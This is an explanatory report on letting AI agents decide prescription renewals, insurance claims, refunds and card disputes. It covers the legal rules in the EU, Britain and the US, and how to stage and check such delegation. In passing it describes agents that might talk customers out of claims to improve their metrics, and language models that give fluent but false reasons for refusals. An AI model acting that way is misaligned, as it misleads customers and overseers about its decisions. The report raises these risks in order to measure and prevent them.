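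The main counterargument is that delay also harms people. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic can prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. His figure includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals won't help them. The estimate makes the trial worth running, but it doesn't show how many extra errors a faster service could justify.

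Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, takes a position between the two camps. She wrote that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", and praised safeguards such as the staged review. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also reports her concern that the pilot had little information about performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. She has warned that suppliers may substantially change an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

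The state has since responded to several of these criticisms. It has started an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the medical board and removed one drug from the list. In May it proposed dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before each renewal, and escalate if the patient answers yes to any of these. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days.

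The office recommended that Doctronic ask for the patient's full medical record or offer a free video consultation, and note the reason if the patient declines both. It decided against requiring access to the record. This keeps the service open to people with no regular doctor, but the software has the least information about them.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots by October, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems have signed on. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one renewal service with the same stages of 250 and 1,000 reviews, in which a clinician steps in at once if a patient shows signs of mania or has thoughts of suicide. State officials have also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. They will have to judge many of these before anyone has published independent results from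 the first pilots.

Research elsewhere does little to fill the gap. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm used laboratory results to prescribe an immune-suppressing drug to transplant patients, and a doctor could veto each prescription. The patients were in hospital under close observation, so the results are a poor guide to how autonomous prescribing would work for someone renewing blood-pressure tablets from home.

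### Small insurance claims

Insurers were automating small claims years before language models became useful. Lemonade, an American company that insures homes, rented flats and pets, announced that its claims bot took three seconds in December 2016 to pay a customer $979 for a stolen coat. The bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 tests for fraud and sent the payment instruction without a person's approval.

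Lemonade said in its 2020 share prospectus that its bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human involvement. In 2021, after public criticism of how it analysed the videos in which customers describe their losses, the company said that it never let AI reject claims. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The difference matters a great deal to customers, because a bot that can refuse claims needs a much lower error rate than one that can only pay them and leaves refusals to a person. Someone also has to look for customers who gave up after the bot refused their claims.

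Three seconds is good evidence that software can be fast, but it was the time for one claim, which the company chose to publicise. Neither speed nor the share of claims a bot completes measures its accuracy, because a bot can complete a claim quickly and still pay the wrong amount. If a customer loses goods worth $420 and the bot offers $300, she may accept, and the insurer's records will show a quick settlement with no complaint. An independent loss adjuster would have to value a random sample of claims from both the bot and the staff to show which pays more accurately.

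In 2025, the German insurer Allianz introduced a group of AI agents in Australia to handle claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. Separate agents check the policy, compare the claim with weather records and look for signs of fraud, and together they prepare a case in less than five minutes. At launch, an employee still made the final decision on payment.

Allianz reported an 80% cut in the time needed to process and settle these claims. The comparison had no control group, but it suggests that an insurer can remove most of the delay while keeping human approval. If collecting the facts takes three days and approving the payment takes two minutes, automating the approval as well saves very little, unless cases wait in a queue for approval. An insurer considering full delegation should measure that wait separately.

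Food spoilage claims are also unusually easy to check, because the insurer can confirm a storm from weather data. The most it can overpay is A$500. Success with these claims would be weak evidence for delegating a claim about a slow leak, where the insurer has to decide whether the damage was sudden or the customer neglected a repair.

### Refunds and card disputes

Banks have written more about software that prepares a dispute than about software that settles one. NatWest's agent sends customers to the right team, and Commonwealth Bank puts fraud disputes through a fixed process. Klarna's totals for its chatbot combine refunds and disputes with ordinary questions, so they don't show how many claims the chatbot decided or how many it got wrong.

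Some card issuers credit small disputed charges automatically, because investigating a $10 charge costs more than refunding it. This requires only a fixed rule, not an AI agent. The rule never refuses anyone, so it avoids wrongful refusals, but it pays some dishonest or mistaken claims. An agent has to do better than both this cheap rule and manual review. For instance, it might recognise that a customer has forgotten a subscription and show her the original order, which avoids a refund she isn't owed.

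A bank could test this by randomly assigning card disputes of up to £100 to staff or the agent. If staff are wrong in 2% of cases and the agent in 3%, the bank would need about 3,800 disputes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An independent expert who spends 12 minutes on each file would need about 1,500 hours to judge all 7,600.

Having the agent and an employee separately decide the same disputes takes much less expert time than assigning each dispute to one of them at random. If they disagree on 5% of 4,000 disputes, the expert reads those 200 cases. Adding 400 cases on which they agreed brings the work to 120 hours. Only one decision can take effect in each case, so this design measures accuracy but not how long customers wait or how often they come back. To measure those, the bank still needs to assign some cases at random, preferably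 after the first test has shown that the agent isn't clearly worse.

The count has to begin when the customer first mentions the charge, not when the bank opens a dispute. Otherwise, an agent that talked customers out of their claims would seem to do well because it would have fewer disputes, shorter waits and hardly any appeals. To catch this, the expert also has to read conversations that ended without a claim, alongside the payment records.

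## What the law requires when no person decides

Even if a fair trial shows that a bank's agent settles card disputes as accurately as its staff, the bank still needs to know whether the law lets the agent decide. That depends mostly on how the decision affects the customer. A European bank can generally let software refund a duplicate fee, but it needs a specific legal ground to let software alone refuse someone a loan.

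### May the decision be fully automated?

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It bars decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal effect on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract with her, when EU or national law authorises them, or when she has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let her ask for a person to step in, explain her side and contest the decision.

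Refunding a duplicate €40 fee in full is unlikely to count as a significant decision. Refusing to return €900 that a customer says a thief took probably does, because she has a legal right to the money if she didn't authorise the payment. The GDPR sets no monetary threshold for significance, so capping the agent's decisions at a low amount doesn't guarantee that the bank complies.

Data protection authorities have read the contract exception narrowly. If a bank could reach the decision in a way that intrudes less on the customer, they don't regard full automation as necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the exception so that a decision could qualify even if a person could have made it. The change would help banks that automate mainly for speed.

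#### Scores that others rely on

A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

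The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from a firm that didn't know how the score worked.

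The same reasoning could apply inside a bank. If an AI assistant recommends refusing a claim, and staff accept its recommendations in 999 cases out of 1,000, a court might conclude that the assistant made the decision. That would go further than the ruling, which concerned two separate companies, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the recommendations are good. But European guidance already treats human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. A reviewer who signs off in 1.2 seconds, as alleged at Cigna, would be unlikely to meet that test.

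#### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, firms have been able to automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but they must tell customers about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

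The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. If an AI agent considers a vulnerable customer's depression when deciding whether to write off her debt, the bank will usually need her explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest, even though considering her illness may benefit her. The bank could instead have a person decide such cases.

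Under the British change, a person no longer has to be involved before a decision is made, only afterwards and only if the customer asks. This makes bounded delegation much easier, because a bank may let its agent refuse claims as well as grant them. But if customers challenge refusals as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to, most wrong refusals will stand.

#### American law and refusals of treatment

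The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The federal rules on disputed payments require the bank to investigate, but they don't require a person to do it. An agent that checks the right records and meets the bank's burden of proof could in principle satisfy them.

Several states have stricter rules for health insurers that refuse to pay for care on medical grounds:

| State | In force since | What the law requires for a refusal |
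|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the adverse decision "wholly or partly", though it may give administrative support |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |

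The differences in wording affect AI assistants as well as agents. Suppose software recommends a refusal, and a doctor reads the file and agrees. This looks lawful in California and, if the doctor forms an independent view, in Arizona. In Texas, the insurer would have to worry that the software had "partly" made the decision. All three laws let insurers approve claims automatically, so they allow one-sided delegation, in which software may grant a request but only a person may refuse it.

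These laws also have a large gap. Many employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law generally keeps state insurance rules from applying to these plans, which cover most Americans who get health insurance through work.

### What oversight is required?

Even where the law lets an agent decide alone, it may require people to supervise the system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out the most detailed duty, which covers uses it classes as *high-risk*. Suppliers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying too readily on its output, override that output and stop the system. A firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

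The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Someone who monitors the system and can step in may be enough, depending on the risk and on how independently the system works. A lender could therefore satisfy the AI Act with a person in the observer role and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if it has no valid ground for refusing loans automatically. The two laws also cover different decisions:

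| Decision about a customer | Significant under Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding a duplicate €40 fee in full | Probably not | No |
| Refusing to refund a disputed €900 payment | Probably | No |
| Refusing a personal loan | Yes | Yes, as an assessment of creditworthiness |
| Setting the price of someone's life or health insurance | Probably | Yes |
| Refusing a small claim on home insurance | Depends on the effect | No |
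| Blocking a payment as suspected fraud | Depends on the effect | No, because the Act excepts fraud detection |

(The middle column is partly a matter of judgement, since courts have decided few of these cases.)

So most everyday customer service is outside the high-risk category, but an agent can move into it during a conversation. A customer disputing a fee may go on to ask for a higher credit limit, and if the agent assesses whether she can afford one, it is doing high-risk work. A bank that wants to stay outside the category needs a decision limit that stops the agent from making that assessment.

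The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. Lenders have gained 16 months to prepare, but the postponement changes very little for a bank that delegates only refunds.

#### The American guidance that leaves agents out

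In the United States, by contrast, three federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on 17 April 2026. Banks had followed the old guidance since 2011 to manage *model risk*, the danger of losses from relying on a faulty model. It called for them to test each model, have independent staff challenge it and review it at least once a year. The three regulators included the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and published the change in *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026).

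The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Suppose a bank uses a fixed rule to refund disputes under $10, a statistical model to score fraud, and an AI agent to settle other disputes up to $200. The guidance covers only the statistical model, although the agent has the most discretion of the three.

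Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. But agents are still subject to supervision even though the guidance excludes them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that banks should still govern excluded tools through their broader risk management. According to a footnote in the guidance, regulators may also act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of models. If an agent rejects a customer's dispute over a charge without a proper investigation, the bank has broken the error rules whether or not the agent counts as a model.

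By June, supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. That same month, Stanley argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks have to face these risks even without guidance.

When they issued the guidance, the agencies said they would "in the near future" ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including agents. They don't seem to have done so by early December, almost eight months later. However, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, titled *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is misleading, because the framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, to mean AI. The framework covers customer service, payments and credit decisions.

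The OCC's (2026) main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC assesses risk by those consequences, how much agency the bank delegates and how closely people oversee the system, and gives little weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

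Under the framework, a bank could choose between prior approval and active monitoring depending on the consequences, the volume of cases and how easily it can reverse a mistake. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Nearly every suggestion in it uses "may" or "could". Banks still have good reason to read the framework, because it shows what an examiner is likely to ask.

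State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. So in practice, oversight of agents in American banks is developing through examiners' questions, and a bank may learn what its supervisor considers adequate only once the agent is running.

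### What is the customer owed?

#### Reasons

Regulation B requires American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It also applies when a bank refuses a customer's request for a higher credit limit. The lender must give the actual reasons for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. Telling her that she scored too low or failed to meet the bank's internal standards isn't enough.

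This requirement is difficult for an agent built on a language model to meet. When asked why it refused a customer, the model can write a fluent, specific explanation that is false, such as one citing her income when her short credit history made the difference. In a safer design, the agent, or preferably a separate scoring rule, records the factors that determined the result before anyone drafts the letter. The language model then only puts those factors into plain words.

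In Europe, a ruling of February 2025 gives customers a similar right, even when the sums involved are small. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data. Sending her the formula would not have been enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the firm claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her right.

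#### Disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026 and covers ordinary customer service as well as high-risk uses. The GDPR requires firms to tell people about significant automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. A banner that reads "You are chatting with our AI assistant" would meet the first duty but not the second, because the customer wouldn't learn that the same software will decide her claim.

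American rules vary by state. In Utah, a business must tell a customer who clearly asks that they are dealing with generative AI. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exception gives clinics a reason to keep a reviewer, but also to claim that a message was reviewed when the check was cursory.

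When Britain's FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI on 24 November, it also warned that firms must communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O’Hanlon, 2026). The FCA's *Consumer Duty* already requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and help them make informed decisions. Mills warns that a single consent at the start may not be enough when an agent acts for months, because a customer may suffer a loss before she knows about the decision that caused it.

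#### Access to a person

Two newer EU laws add rights beyond those in Article 22. Since June 2026, consumers who buy a financial service at a distance through a firm's online tools have had the right to ask to deal with a person before they sign the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Since 20 November 2026, if a lender assesses a loan applicant's creditworthiness automatically, the applicant has had the right to get an explanation from a person, give their view and have the lender review its decision. Both laws are directives, so the details depend on each country's law.

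Honouring these rights requires trained staff. A firm that delegates 90% of its decisions and dismisses 90% of its reviewers may be unable to honour the requests it gets after a faulty update.

Customers in Britain have no general right to have a person handle every query, but the Consumer Duty encourages firms to offer one. Mills accepts that AI could make support easier to reach, but notes that firms may still need people for complex or sensitive matters.

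### Who answers for errors?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is the February 2024 small-claims decision about Air Canada's bereavement discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

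Rivers applied the ordinary law of *negligent misrepresentation*. A firm is liable if it owes a customer a duty of care and carelessly tells her something untrue, and she suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

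The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada produced little evidence in its defence. The case also concerned an older chatbot that gave information but made no decisions. The principle is still hard to avoid, because a firm that chooses to use software to answer customers is better placed than they are to find the software's mistakes. A bank should expect the same treatment if its agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no claim.

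The ruling also matters for decision limits. If an agent promises £300 but code then blocks the payment, a customer who reasonably relied on the promise may still have a claim against the bank.

#### Suppliers

An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be sued or prosecuted (Mills, citing the Law Commission, which reviews English law). Responsibility therefore falls on the firm that uses the system, on its supplier or on individual people. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Under this approach, those firms' regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

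Suppliers of AI agents may need their own licence. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA warned companies they can't avoid authorisation by calling themselves technology providers. The regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch and others only after they gain new functions. This matters most for companies that offer agents directly to the public. A bank that buys an agent to handle its own disputes already has a licence, and it remains liable to its customers whatever the terms of its contract with the supplier.

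In the EU, a new product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. This could help a patient who took the wrong medicine because of a faulty renewal system. The law doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose bank wrongly kept her €900 couldn't use it.

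#### Senior managers

Britain also holds individuals to account. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each important area of a financial firm has a named manager. When the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager if it shows that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. She is at risk if she let an AI agent decide cases without finding out how often it was wrong, though a mistake by the agent doesn't automatically make her guilty.

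The nearest precedent is a computer system failure at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly, and that he had accepted the supplier's assurances too readily. A manager who buys an AI agent based on a sales presentation and a benchmark score could be in a similar position.

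Mills finds that the regime works well as long as a person makes the decision. When the person only approves what the AI has prepared, oversight becomes harder, though it is still clear who is accountable. The most serious problem arises when the person only observes, because the named manager remains responsible but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control, particularly if the supplier keeps changing the model. Mills sees a similar pattern for the Consumer Duty, where firms will find it harder to prove that customers understood what was happening and got good outcomes.

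### New rules or the existing ones

Mills concludes that Britain's framework is sound and should adapt gradually. Few respondents to the review wanted to replace the framework, and no firm asked for a different model of accountability. They wanted the FCA to explain how the present rules apply, especially what counts as "reasonable steps" when an AI agent decides.

The FCA gave a partial answer in *AI in financial services* (2026), its promised examples of good and poor practice, which it published on 19 October and updated on 1 December. The examples draw on its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. They include a warning about overreliance on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. O'Hanlon (2026) also reports, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that by the end of November the regulator was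 telling firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. A Latham & Watkins note, published by LawFuel as *Law & AI* (2026), presents the examples as a way for firms to apply the existing framework. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the FCA expects, and sees a gap in senior managers' accountability (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Other lawyers expect the FCA to take enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

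The case for keeping the existing rules is that they regulate results. A bank must investigate a disputed payment properly whether it uses clerks, a script or an agent, so a new technology doesn't create a loophole. Detailed rules also go out of date, and the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI before they began to apply. In the United States, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use.

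Those who want new rules reply that general duties usually take effect after the harm is done. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal never complains, so neither the ombudsman nor a court will find the error. In January 2026, Britain's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, criticised the regulators for a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The Mills Review followed that criticism, as Computer Weekly notes in *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

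American critics have a stronger complaint, because their regulators removed the old guidance without writing anything binding for agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that rules written for statistical models didn't fit language models but argues that leaving nothing in their place is dangerous. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The OCC's November framework fills some of the gap in guidance but sets no enforceable standards. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to go in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

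For small refunds and simple claims, the existing duties seem adequate because they already determine who must investigate, pay and explain. But no regulator has yet published the error rate it would tolerate in an agent's refusals, or how often a reviewer must demonstrably disagree with the agent for the review to count as meaningful. The FCA could settle much of this by publishing worked examples with numbers, which would be faster to write and easier to revise than a statute.

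The argument for new powers is stronger where no single firm can solve the problem. If one supplier's update makes the agents of 30 banks refuse valid claims in the same week, each bank can switch off its own agent, but none can inspect the supplier or see the pattern across all 30. Britain can already place critical suppliers under direct supervision if their failure would threaten the financial system. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to extend those powers to cases that don't pose that threat.

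## Running the delegation: owners, staged release, checks and redress

Without an official limit on an agent's error rate, a bank that delegates decisions has to set its own and check that the agent meets it. Suppose a British bank gets 400 requests a day for refunds of fees of up to £40. Staff grant about 300 of them, and a reviewer checks each refund before it goes out. The bank wants an AI agent to make those 300 refunds alone and pass the other 100 requests to staff. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

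### The written mandate

The bank should first ask whether it needs an agent. Arora and colleagues want teams to record why a simpler design wouldn't work, and they rule out an agent where a fixed workflow already performs adequately. By that test, the bank shouldn't use an agent to refund duplicate fees, because a nightly program can find them in the ledger and repay them before the customer notices. An agent is more useful when the reason for the refund is in the customer's message. For example, a customer might explain that she missed a payment because the bank's app was down, and the agent would have to connect her message with the fee and the outage record.

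The bank then puts the agent's authority in writing. Firms often leave such decisions buried in prompts and software settings, according to Arora and colleagues, and a compliance officer is unlikely to read them there. A mandate for the fee refunds could fit on one page:

| Entry | For the fee refunds | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repay fees that resulted from the bank's own mistakes | The agent gradually takes on other kinds of payment |
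| May do alone | Refund such a fee in full, up to £40, to the account that paid it | Large losses, or payments to a thief's account |
| May only propose | Goodwill payments and partial refunds | A customer accepts less than the bank owes her |
| Must never do | Refuse a refund, or change a limit or a customer's details | Wrong refusals that no employee sees |
| Must pass on | Signs of fraud, hardship or a wider complaint | A small refund closes a large complaint |
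| Owner | The head of current accounts, with a named deputy | Each team assumes that another is watching |
| Changes | The owner proposes, compliance approves, engineers carry out | A team with a long queue raises the limit itself |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the fee policy changes | The permission outlives the reasons for it |

The mandate has to state things an employee would take for granted. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, notes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced adviser knows without being told that a bereaved customer asking about a £12 fee may need help with much more than the fee.

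The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital economy agency, IMDA, is some of the most detailed official guidance on who should be responsible for an agent. It has senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, and security teams look for ways to attack them. The framework would let a firm make a department accountable for an agent. A named person is safer, because someone has to be reachable at night to decide whether to switch the agent off.

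IMDA also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A head of current accounts who may approve refunds of up to £500 could let the agent approve refunds of up to £40, but a team leader with a £25 limit couldn't. The rule is harder to apply to volume, because an agent could make 300 refunds a day and no employee could. The mandate therefore also needs a cap on the daily total.

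Changes to the agent's instructions need the same approval as changes to its limits. An engineer who adds "be generous with customers who have had a bad experience" may increase payouts more than a manager who raises the cap from £40 to £45.

The bank should also write down in advance what would count as success, so that it isn't tempted to pick whichever measure looks best after seeing the results. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a hospital keeps an agent that coordinates discharges only if it cuts delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. The bank could require the typical wait for a refund to fall from four days to one, with no more errors or repeat contacts than when staff handle refunds.

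Many firms seem to lack such documents. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled on LinkedIn had no operational governance framework for agents, but the respondents were self-selected, so the figure is a weak guide to the industry. They also examined regulatory filings by 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI. Only 24 reported a formal governance policy, though a firm might have one without mentioning it in a filing. None of this evidence concerns customer service.

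### Release in stages

In the first stage, the agent recommends and staff decide. Staff should record their own decision before they see the recommendation, because people tend to anchor on a machine's suggestion. An expert can then read the cases where the two differ. This stage is cheap and puts no customer at risk, but it doesn't test how well the agent questions customers, because an employee has already done that part of the work.

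In the second stage, the agent talks to the customer and prepares the refund and the message, and an employee approves both. This lets the bank check whether the agent asks the right questions and uses its tools properly. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent calls the right tool with the right inputs and permissions, in the right order. An agent could correctly recommend a refund in the first stage and then prepare it for a closed account in the second.

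Approval is useful evidence only if approvers notice mistakes. IMDA advises firms to audit human oversight regularly, and one way is to plant errors. The bank could mix 50 deliberately wrong refunds into the queue and use software to stop them from reaching a customer. If approvers catch 30, their catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The bank should tell approvers that it does this, or they may reasonably see it as a trap.

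IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. This helps tired approvers, but a short request can leave out a fact they need to make the decision. A sensible compromise is to keep the request to a few lines, link to the underlying records, and track how often approvers open them.

In the third stage, the agent acts alone, at first on about 5% of the eligible refunds, or 15 a day. The bank should choose these at random, because it would learn little about the other 285 if it picked the easiest ones. It can then let the agent handle a quarter of the refunds and later all of them. Goodwill payments can stay in the second stage permanently.

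Two cases from Singapore roughly follow this approach. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes how Dayos, an automation company, runs an agent for internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, subject to a biweekly audit. It proposes fixes for moderately serious problems but needs a person's approval to carry them out, and it may not change anyone's permissions. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, first gave AI coding assistants only to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without external tools. During this period, it set up central logging, tested its defences against attack and made approvals less tiring.

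Both cases concern internal software, and the published summary doesn't give error rates, so they show that staged release is practical but not how many mistakes it prevents. IMDA's advice to begin with trained or experienced users is hard to follow in customer service. The bank could start with employees who hold accounts there, which would be a good way to find technical faults. But the agent would probably do better with employees than with the public, because employees know what the fees are called and how the bank works.

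#### Disagreement over access to payments

FINRA's latest advice seems to rule out the third stage. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's oversight report for 2027 suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. An agent that refunds fees has to affect at least one of these systems.

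The bank could keep the agent out of the payment system by having it write a request, which separate code checks before making the payment. This protects against an agent that tries to pay someone else, but it may not satisfy FINRA's concern, because money would still leave the bank without a person's approval. FINRA's practices are suggestions for brokerage firms, where a mistaken transfer can be much larger than £40.

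Singapore has been more open to small automatic payments. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). A-Team Insight reports that firms have tested the approach with agents that handle routine payments within predefined limits. But Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is not official guidance or a statement of supervisors' expectations. A bank can therefore find respectable support for either position, and should ask its own supervisor before the third stage begins.

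### What a clean run proves

Suppose staff check n of the agent's refunds and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to ln(20)/n, and since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the bound is about 3/n.

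| Checked refunds with no error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong refunds a day at that rate, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Finding no errors in 250 cases, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, still allows for an error rate of 1.2%. That rate might be too high for prescriptions, but it is tolerable for fee refunds, because 3.6 wrong refunds a day cost the bank at most £144.

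If staff find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 cases, and with two errors it is about 6.3/n, or 2.5%. A bank that insists on no errors will often reject a good agent. If it requires 600 clean refunds and the true error rate is 0.2%, the agent has a 30% chance of passing. A longer test that tolerates a few errors is fairer. A test that allows up to three errors in 1,550 refunds supports the same 0.5% bound as 600 clean refunds, and the same agent would pass it about 62% of the time.

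The bank has to set the number of cases before it starts the test. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 250 correct refunds in a row, almost any agent will eventually pass. An agent that gets 2% of cases wrong would pass after about 7,800 refunds on average, or 26 working days at 300 a day.

The bound is also valid only if checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the bound after 250 apparently clean cases is 2%, not 1.2%. The cases must also be independent. If 200 of the 250 refunds followed the same app failure, the agent has faced only about 51 different situations, and the bound is nearer 6%.

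#### Rare and severe errors

An agent with a low average error rate may still make rare but serious mistakes. Suppose one request in 2,000 comes from a customer who has left an abusive partner, and the partner can still read messages on her account. If the agent confirms her refund and mentions her new address, it could put her in danger. A random sample of 250 requests has an 88% chance of containing no such case. Collecting 300 such cases in live service would take 600,000 requests, or about six years.

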